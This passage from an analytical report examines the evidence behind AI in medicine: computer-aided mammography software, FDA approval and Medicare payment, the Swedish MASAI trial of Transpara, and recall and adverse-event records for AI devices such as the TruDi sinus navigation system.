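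The argument's weak step is assuming that a marked cancer will be found, because a mark helps only if the radiologist believes it. The steady callback rate is also ambiguous, since we would expect it if the radiologists were ignoring the marks.

The maker of a rival program, Second Look, tried to allow for this. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) reports that the software marked 63% of 177 missed cancers. The maker then discounted each marked cancer by the share of three panel radiologists who would have acted on it unaided. That left about 80 cancers, or 26% of the largest plausible number of misses.

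In a separate study, ten radiologists read 3,946 new mammograms, first without Second Look's marks and then with them. With the marks, they sent 20 more women for further tests, which raised the rate from 16.6% to 17.2%. FDA considered the increase insignificant, but the study did not measure how many cancers the radiologists found. The same radiologists had sent only 13.3% of women for further tests in the months before the study. FDA attributed the difference to natural variation, but taking part in the study may have changed how they read. FDA approved Second Look without consulting its panel because, it said, the panel had already seen much the same information.

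R2's estimates of the benefit also changed. In 1999 it estimated 12,800 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening found. FDA later approved a claim of 30,500 for a newer version, then replaced it in February 2002, according to a copy of its record, *P970058 S012*. The new claim was that the software could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, and only in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier.

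### Medicare payment and the spread of the software

In 2001, three years after the approval, radiologists used detection software on less than 5% of US screening mammograms. In December 2000, Congress had passed a law that added $15 to Medicare's payment when a clinic converted a film to a digital image and analyzed it with software (AuntMinnie, *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*). This additional payment was $17.14 in 2002 and rose to $19.13 in March 2003 (AuntMinnie, *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement*, 2003). By 2008, radiologists used the software on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

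Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, told Health Imaging's *AIM* that use of computer-aided mammography "skyrocketed" after Congress required Medicare to cover it. His paper, *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010), also looked at the lobbying behind the law. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes the coverage more sympathetically, as Medicare's response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms for low fees.

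Payment was probably only one cause of the software's spread. Clinics were replacing film with digital machines in the same years, which made the software easier to add, and the 2000 law also paid more for digital mammograms. But authorization alone had led to very little use of the software.

### Two large studies of ordinary practice

Fenton led the first large study of the software in community clinics. It came out in 2007, when AuntMinnie covered it in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. His team used the records of 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after.

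*Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, in The Hospitalist, describes a larger study led by Constance Lehman and published in 2015. The study covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, who used the software on about 496,000 of them.

| | 1998–2002, seven facilities before | 1998–2002, same facilities after | 2003–2009, without software | 2003–2009, with software |
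|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women called back, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, facilities called back about 30 more women per 1,000 after they got the software, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000, but the facilities found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 women. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 callbacks and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Sensitivity rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer.

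Lehman's team studied far more cancers, 3,159 in all, and found no gain in sensitivity. It also did not find the earlier increase in false alarms. Better software, digital images or radiologists who had grown used to dismissing marks could each explain that difference. The most worrying result is that the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman's team urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and clinics may have used the software more on difficult cases.

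Other studies were more favorable. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a group led by Gromet found in 2008 that a single reader caught more cancers with the software, though callbacks rose slightly. The study compared these readings with earlier ones, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

A British randomized trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), is stronger evidence. It compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, while callbacks were slightly higher with the software (3.9% against 3.4%). Because two readers usually find more cancers than one, the result suggests that the software helped. The software may have helped more in Britain because radiologists there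 call back far fewer women than in the United States, or the trial's readers may have used it more carefully than radiologists in a busy clinic would.

### Why the marks helped so little

The software marked most examinations. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test on 120 sets of films, it made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. Lehman's team estimated that, at best, the software would lead radiologists to one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, and that they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who routinely dismiss marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

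The 120-case test also shows how a reader study can make the trade-off look better than it is. With the software, 19 radiologists recognized 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also called back 24% of the healthy cases instead of 17%. A quarter of the cases had cancer, so there were about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer recognized. In a clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes in accuracy would produce about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer recognized. That is close to Fenton's 157 callbacks, although the match is partly coincidental because the test used only cancers that radiologists had already missed once.

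Some radiologists also seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Patient Care describes a reader study in which radiologists found 82.7% of the cancers marked by the software when they read without it and 83.1% when they read with it. For visible cancers that the software failed to mark, the share they found fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. If radiologists in ordinary practice behaved the same way, this could explain the lower sensitivity in Lehman's subgroup. FDA had assumed in 2002 that Second Look would not cause more missed cancers if radiologists followed the instructions, but it couldn't check whether they did.

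The software was also better at detecting calcifications than masses, which affected the kinds of cancer it helped to find. Calcifications are a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. With the software, this condition rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found at Fenton's seven facilities, and Lehman's team also found more of it. Finding more could help if it means catching cancer earlier, but many of these growths develop slowly, so it may save few lives.

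### The end of separate payment and the move to Class II

Lehman's team estimated that the software cost more than $400 million a year, and Fenton called on Medicare to stop paying for it. In 2017, new billing codes included the software in the price of the mammogram, so clinics now receive the same payment whether or not they use it.

FDA had been considering a lower risk class for these devices since 2015. In its 2018 proposal, FDA said it had approved 11 of them since 1998 and had enough regulatory experience to write special controls. It also cited their safety record. FDA had received one report of harm or malfunction since 1998, and the only recall in the previous ten years involved a company that had sold its product without approval.

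That record can't show whether the software harmed patients in the way Fenton's study suggests. At the seven facilities alone, women had about 90 more biopsies than they would have had at the earlier rate. A doctor who orders a biopsy that turns out to be benign has little reason to report a device malfunction, so such biopsies would not appear in FDA's reports. FDA knew of the research, and its proposal cites a later study by Fenton among the sources for its list of risks, which includes false positives and lower sensitivity when radiologists do not follow the reading instructions.

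The final order took effect in February 2020. It requires better reader performance, which is arguably a better test than the marked-up old films of 1998. Still, reader studies have the weaknesses described above, and FDA's guidance on testing such software, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, has an appendix on sources of bias in them. In the proposal, FDA also said that a maker whose technology differs from its predicate's may only need to compare the two on the same images.

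One commenter asked FDA to require periodic retraining of radiologists and a quality assurance process for each device. FDA declined both requests, along with the request for data after sale, and relied on labeling and its general manufacturing rules. FDA argued that it had never required studies after approval. That appears to conflict with another record, *P970058 S003*, which lists its approval of a post-approval study protocol for ImageChecker in February 1999, though perhaps FDA meant something narrower. According to FDA's notice, Harrison.ai's petition would have gone further by exempting this device type from 510(k) review under certain conditions.

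### Strict review without the right evidence

This case is a poor fit for the claim that lighter rules make deployment faster but less safe. The software went through the strictest US route in about six months, spread when Medicare began to pay for it, and then did little for patients. The failure was in the evidence that FDA accepted, which did not compare how many cancers radiologists found in ordinary screening with and without the software. A lighter route might have done no better, so the case does not support one.

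Fenton's team estimated that a study comparing separate groups would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect of computer-aided detection on sensitivity, which no small company could have paid for before its first sale. The British trial needed far fewer because it compared the two ways of reading on the same women's films. FDA could perhaps have required a trial of that kind for products to stay on the market, or Medicare could have required one for payment.

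### Whether newer neural networks are different

Makers of current software can reply that the technology has changed. ImageChecker already had a neural network, but that network, as Hardin describes it, learned from hundreds of mammograms and looked for features that engineers had chosen. Current networks are trained on far more images and learn for themselves which features matter, and they can grade a whole examination as well as mark spots on it. ScreenPoint's Transpara had an area under the curve of 0.949 on ordinary mammograms in its 2021 test, whereas the older software marked most healthy cases.

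Greater accuracy does not solve the problem of how radiologists respond to the software. In ScreenPoint's 2018 reader study, Transpara improved the radiologists' average area under the curve by only 0.02, and the radiologists in the survey on brain bleeds rarely trusted software that contradicted them. Using a program to grade examinations and set how many radiologists read each one can avoid part of this problem, because no radiologist has to change their mind about a mark.

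The best evidence for the reply is the Swedish randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists using Transpara found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. ImageChecker spread across the United States without a comparable trial. But Swedish screening normally uses two readers, while most American clinics use one, so the trial does not show how much the software would help a radiologist who reads alone.

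## The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial began in southern Sweden in April 2021. Radiologists used Transpara, which was already on sale in Europe, to read the screening mammograms of half the women. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without it, as usual. The researchers counted the cancers each method found and, over the next two years, those it had missed. None of the studies behind the approval of the older detection software did this. The trial's main result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

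### How the trial worked

Region Skåne, the regional health authority, was responsible for the trial. Its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), sets out the design. Any woman aged 40 to 74 who was eligible for routine screening could take part unless she opted out. Neither she nor the nurse who took the images knew which group she was in. In the AI group, reading went as follows:

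1. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total.
3. The radiologists saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious spots, then decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.
4. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the radiologists called the woman back by default unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

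Most of the reduction in work comes from step 2. If nine women in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%.

The trial changed the number of readers, the information they had and the default for the riskiest cases all at once, so it can't show which change increased cancer detection. The radiologists also knew when they were reading in the AI group, and some may have been more careful because no colleague would check their work.

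### Three rounds of results

In 2023, the researchers first published a safety check on 80,033 women to see whether radiologists were finding fewer cancers with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that detection was slightly higher with AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and that radiologists called back 2.2% of women screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it.

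The results for all the women came out in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The last set of results covered interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one.

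| Published | Women | Measure | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,033 | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2023 | 80,033 | False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

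Clinics using the older software in Fenton's study called back about 30 more women per 1,000 and found almost no more cancers. In MASAI, callbacks differed by about 2 per 1,000 at the interim check, and radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the full trial. The gain in sensitivity was larger in extremely dense breasts, where tumors are harder to see (71.1% against 60%; Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

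The two-reader group does not seem to have been an unusually weak comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German program, which also uses two readers, found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

### Non-inferior, but not shown to be better

The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would succeed if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% above the rate with two readers. This is a non-inferiority test, used to check whether a new method is worse by more than a fixed margin, and it suits a method whose main attraction is that it saves work. The size of the margin is a value judgment. Twenty percent of the two-reader rate is 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers were willing to accept up to about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women to reduce reading substantially.

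The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (a ratio of 0.88). But the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so chance could easily have shifted the ratio. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which makes the data compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The method narrowly passed because 18% is below the 20% margin.

The trial would have shown that AI reduced interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1. If the two methods led to the same rate of interval cancers, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

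Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). They present these counts as descriptive, without a test of significance.

### Where the extra sensitivity came from

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which appear after screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 265 without. The AI group therefore had about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer interval cancers.

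If all 75 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 75 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, it would have had only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore growing too slowly to cause symptoms that soon. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

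In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. Results from the next screening round would help show whether the benefit is real, because the two-reader group should then have more cancers left to find. MASAI has no data on deaths, which would take many more years to collect.

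The trial also tested a single product in one part of Sweden, with experienced readers who were used to a low callback rate. A program with less experienced staff might save as much reading but find fewer extra cancers.

### A trial that no regulator required

Transpara had its CE mark before the first woman enrolled in MASAI, and the FDA cleared the same version seven weeks into the trial. Neither authorization depended on the trial, which Region Skåne and the researchers chose to run. Gommers and colleagues list the Swedish Cancer Society, a confederation of regional cancer centers and the Swedish government as funders, but not ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara.

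The best outcome evidence for any product discussed so far therefore came from a health system that wanted to know whether it could safely use fewer readers. Few buyers can produce such evidence. Sweden could because its public program invites the whole eligible population and can follow women afterward.

### Almost five years for one version

| Date | Trial | Software |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | First woman enrolls | Trial uses version 1.7 |
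| June 2021 | | FDA clears version 1.7 |
| December 2022 | Last woman enrolls | |
| 2023 | Interim safety results | |
| December 2024 | Two years since the last enrollment | Version 2.1 available for clinical use |
| 2025 | Full results on cancers found and workload | |
| January 2026 | Results on interval cancers | |

Enrollment took 20 months, and the wait for interval cancers took another two years. Linking the data, analyzing it and publishing the result took about 13 months more. More money or staff could shorten enrollment and the final 13 months, but not the two-year wait.

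This is the strongest case against requiring outcome trials before sale. Under such a rule, version 1.7 would have reached the market in 2026, more than a year after its successor was ready. If the software works as well elsewhere as it did in Sweden, screening would also have found fewer cancers during the delay. In Norway, for example, about 250,000 women attend screening each year, so finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 would mean about 350 more a year. Nobody knows how many of those women would have lived longer. But the same rule would also have kept the older US software out of clinics until someone had measured its false alarms.

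A regulator could require less than the full trial before sale. The numbers of cancers found and false alarms are available soon after screening, and the interim analysis in 2023 already showed that the new method was not finding fewer cancers. Requiring these results before sale, and interval cancer results afterwards, would have delayed sale by roughly two years instead of five, and the early results would have revealed the problems with a product like ImageChecker.

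The other difficulty is that the result may no longer apply once the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on the cancers they had missed, giving the top score to 44.5% of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Of these, 24 lost their top score and 23 gained one.

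Under the MASAI rules, the update would send 10.7% of women to two readers instead of 10.1%, so the saving in work would barely change. The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 25.2%, which could mean more false alarms. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice is still unknown. But a comparison like theirs is much quicker than a new trial and would probably reveal a serious loss of accuracy. One outcome trial followed by a stored-image comparison for each update seems a workable compromise, as long as updates remain modest.

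### Other prospective studies

Several other studies have tested AI on mammograms as women came in for screening, but they were designed to answer different questions. The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared reading with and without AI in the national program. Radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI, and the share of called-back women who had cancer was 20% higher. The study was not randomized, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed in ways that favored one method.

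ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone was also non-inferior (0.98). AI-STREAM, in South Korea, is closer to American practice because one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with no significant change in callbacks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with these two studies but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies compared different things.

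Prospective studies can also show how radiologists read scans with AI's help, which a simulation on old images cannot. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which AI read first and passed only high-risk scans to a radiologist. This cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that the original readers had found. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers than the usual two readers.

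Two larger efforts should address some of MASAI's limits. Norway is running randomized trials of Transpara, the first with a target of about 140,000 women (Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*). In that trial, radiologists don't see the AI's results when they first read a mammogram, which should separate the effect of the AI choosing the number of readers from the effect of its marks. Recruitment began in November 2024, and the project runs until 2033. In November 2026, England started a £10 million trial that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

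AI can also pick out women who need a different test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified women at high risk among those whose mammograms were negative. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI scan than among those who did not. The benefit here comes from the extra scan, so a program would also need enough MRI capacity to offer it.

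### American women and the American trial

American women can already have their mammograms read with Transpara or another FDA-cleared product. Each clinic decides whether to buy the software and gets no extra payment for using it. Some centers use AI to speed up care. The University of California, San Francisco, says it uses AI to identify the women at highest risk and offer them same-day follow-up (UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026)).

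In *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, the patient information site DenseBreast-info tells Americans that AI finds 1.0 to 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The upper figure equals the gain in MASAI, which took place in a program with two readers per mammogram and very few callbacks. American clinics usually have one reader per mammogram and call back about 9% of women, so AI might help more there than in Sweden, or it might add to an already high number of false alarms.

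A US randomized trial will test this at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Washington. Radiologists will read three-dimensional mammograms with and without AI for two years, and researchers will follow the women for another year. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography* cites the poor record of older detection software as a reason for the trial. The trial had approval by January 2026, but even if it starts promptly, results on missed cancers are unlikely before 2029, more than ten years after the FDA first cleared Transpara.

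## Recalls, injury reports and safety notices

Large outcome trials such as MASAI cover very few products. For the rest, public evidence of harm comes mostly from records that manufacturers, hospitals and regulators make after something goes wrong. Two recent studies used these records to test whether AI devices with less published evidence fail more often. A failure is far more likely to be recorded when a device misleads a surgeon than when it overlooks a tumor.

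### How a failure gets on record

In the United States, most of the duty to report falls on device makers. When a maker learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it has 30 days to tell the FDA. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have lighter duties, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They must report a death to the FDA and the maker within 10 working days, but a serious injury only to the maker, unless they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions, and these rules don't cover doctors' offices.

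The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). They often lack detail, and several can describe the same incident, so they can suggest a problem but can't establish its cause or how common it is. MAUDE is also incomplete. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general that found at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted because the FDA had let some makers send incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

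In March 2026 FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. The replacement may have been late, since in mid-July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system doesn't change anyone's duty to report. The system should make reports easier to search, but it won't make hospitals file more of them.

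A recall is usually the maker's own decision. In US usage the word covers corrections as well as removals, so a maker can "recall" a program by sending out a software update while hospitals keep using it. FDA grades recalls from Class I, for a reasonable chance of serious injury or death, down to Class III. Device risk classes are numbered the other way, with Class I as the lowest risk.

In the EU, makers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. These include harm that a device causes indirectly, so a wrong diagnosis can qualify. EU law encourages doctors and hospitals to report incidents but doesn't require it, although individual countries can. The public can't read these reports, but national authorities post field safety notices on their websites. Makers send these notices to users when they correct or withdraw a product.

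China's monitoring rules, in force since 2019, require more of hospitals than the American rules do. A hospital that learns of a suspected adverse event must tell the maker and report it to a national system, within 7 days for a death and 20 days for a serious injury or an event that could have led to one. The national monitoring center publishes yearly totals by type of device but not the individual reports, so outsiders can't look up reports on a particular lung nodule program. The rules also don't settle which errors by AI software count as adverse events, a gap that NMPA promised in June 2025 to fill.

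### Two studies of recalled AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 FDA-cleared AI devices of all kinds in the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The paper also reports 182 recall events, but it counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so one device can contribute many. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

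Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This is a share of recall events, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), mistakenly presented the figure as twice the usual recall rate. The share is also high partly because so many AI devices are new. If a device cleared in early 2024 was recalled by November 2024, the recall necessarily came within a year of clearance.

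Lee and colleagues' finding most relevant to regulation is that the odds of a recall, adjusted for other factors, were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The adjusted odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast.

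*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices audited by Windecker and colleagues, all authorized by FDA by the end of August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorization. The team also searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 separate safety notices about 39 of the 903 devices. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the team found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice.

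| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary reports a clinical study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Public summary states there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Public summary doesn't mention one either way | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But software sold with hardware had nearly six times the recall rate of software alone. A scanner can overheat or have a faulty connection, which can't happen to a program that only reads stored images. If makers of scanners with built-in AI are also less likely to report clinical studies, hardware explains some of the higher recall rate among devices without a study.

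Hardware alone could produce the gap in the table if 57% of the devices without a study included it, compared with 5% of those with one. This rough calculation assumes that clinical studies make no difference and that every device has the average recall rate for its type, 12.1% with hardware or 2.1% without. The real difference in hardware is unlikely to be that large, so hardware probably explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

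Ren and colleagues separated these factors with a statistical model that produces hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups of devices. The ratio for software with hardware was 4.45, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66, well above 1. Devices whose summaries don't mention whether there was a study had a ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had one, about half the ratio implied by the table. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with recalls being anywhere from 16% less frequent to three and a half times as frequent. The team still classed this as an increased risk because it required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

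The 1.39 figure does not apply to devices whose summaries state that there was no study. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the model's estimated chance of recall in the first year was 4.9% if the summary stated that there was no study and 3.7% if there was a study, a ratio of about 1.3, again with wide uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.8 has an interval that excludes 1, but their model did not adjust for hardware. It adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether FDA cleared the device before 2020. The large makers of scanners are mostly public companies, so adjusting for company type may have removed part of the hardware effect, but probably not all of it. Ren and colleagues' estimate of 1.39 may be too low. Their method pulls weak associations toward no effect because 43 recalls are very few for a model with more than 30 candidate factors.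 A modest link between missing evidence and recalls seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

Even a precise estimate would not show that missing studies cause recalls. Devices that go through clinical studies differ from other devices in what they do and who makes them, and a summary can omit a study that FDA saw. A recall also shows that someone found a problem and acted on it, so a company that investigates complaints carefully may recall more products than a careless competitor yet harm fewer patients.

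Ren and colleagues write in their abstract that problems with use, such as operating a device differently from how the maker intended, most often triggered recalls. Their data don't fully support this. They found such problems in the reports or notices for 12 of the recalled devices, but those reports may concern a different fault from the one that led to the recall.

### A navigation system in sinus surgery

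The Reuters investigation centered on the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons operate in the sinuses, close to the brain and the carotid arteries. A pad generates a magnetic field, a sensor in the tip of the instrument detects it, and the system displays the tip's position on a CT or MRI scan taken earlier. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

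The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change. Afterward it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull.

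Two patients of the surgeon Marc Dean had strokes and sued in Texas. He operated on Erin Ralph on June 23, 2022 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1436*, 2026) and on Donna Fernihough on May 19, 2023 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1528*). Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems and that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

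Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations or establish whether Dean gave the warning, because a court order restricts access to the supporting documents. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to the injuries.

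The rise in reports is hard to interpret because we don't know how many operations used the system. Reports rose from roughly 3 to 25 a year, so use would have had to grow about eightfold to account for the whole increase, which is possible for a young product. Some of the reports may also be duplicates.

It is also unclear why the AI would cause this kind of error. TruDi has located the instrument by magnetic tracking since before 2021, while Acclarent described the AI as identifying anatomy and planning a path. A position error could come from the tracking, from poor alignment of the patient with the scan, or from other changes in the same software updates.

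Two recalls support the idea that TruDi sometimes displayed the wrong position, though neither record mentions AI:

- In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using one surgical scraping tool with the system until they had installed new software. The software could show the tool's tip in the wrong place, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change. The recall covered 141 units and listed cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible consequences.
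- In October 2025 Integra recalled 1,198 adapters, because certain versions of the adapter and the patient tracker together might not meet the accuracy specification (RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025)).

The 2023 recall shows that an ordinary software change could introduce a dangerous error. It does not confirm the two patients' claims, because it came after their operations and concerned a different instrument from the balloon used in them.

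FDA cleared a later version, TruDi V3, on July 21, 2023, 28 days after receiving the application, based on a comparison with V2. According to the summary on Innolitics, the maker submitted bench tests and simulated procedures but no clinical data. The average error in the simulated procedures was 1.2 mm, within the 2 mm specification. The summary doesn't show whether FDA had reviewed the 2021 update that added the AI.

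### Failures that leave no report

TruDi produced reports because the alleged injuries were sudden and severe and happened while the device was in use. Most imaging AI fails less visibly. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list, and only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One of the few about image reading alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labeled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report does not claim any patient was harmed, and Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes the program, says the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

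Suppose a man has a chest CT scan after a fall. The software doesn't mark a 7 mm nodule in his lung, and the busy radiologist reports the lungs as clear. Eighteen months later he starts coughing up blood, and a different hospital diagnoses lung cancer. If a doctor there looks up the old scan and sees the nodule, the obvious explanation is that the radiologist missed it. The software's output may no longer be on file. Even if it is, the product hasn't malfunctioned, because its label states that it misses some nodules. Nobody complains to the maker, so the maker has nothing to investigate and FDA receives no report.

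*Artificial Intelligence in Otolaryngology*, a statement from the American academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons (AAO-HNS), says that doctors "remain ultimately responsible for patient care". This professional norm is sensible for doctors, but it also means that an error involving software tends to be recorded, if at all, as a human error.

A single hospital would struggle to spot the pattern even if it looked for it. If it scanned 2,000 people a year, 20 of whom had early lung cancer, and an update lowered the software's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the software would miss 6 cancers a year instead of 4. The yearly number varies by about that much at random, so the hospital would need around 140 cancers, or seven years of scans, to have a good chance of noticing the change. Many hospitals together could notice it much sooner, but only if they linked scans to later diagnoses.

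Harm from false alarms is just as hard to trace, as with the extra biopsies in Fenton's mammography study.

### Lower accuracy at new hospitals and too much trust

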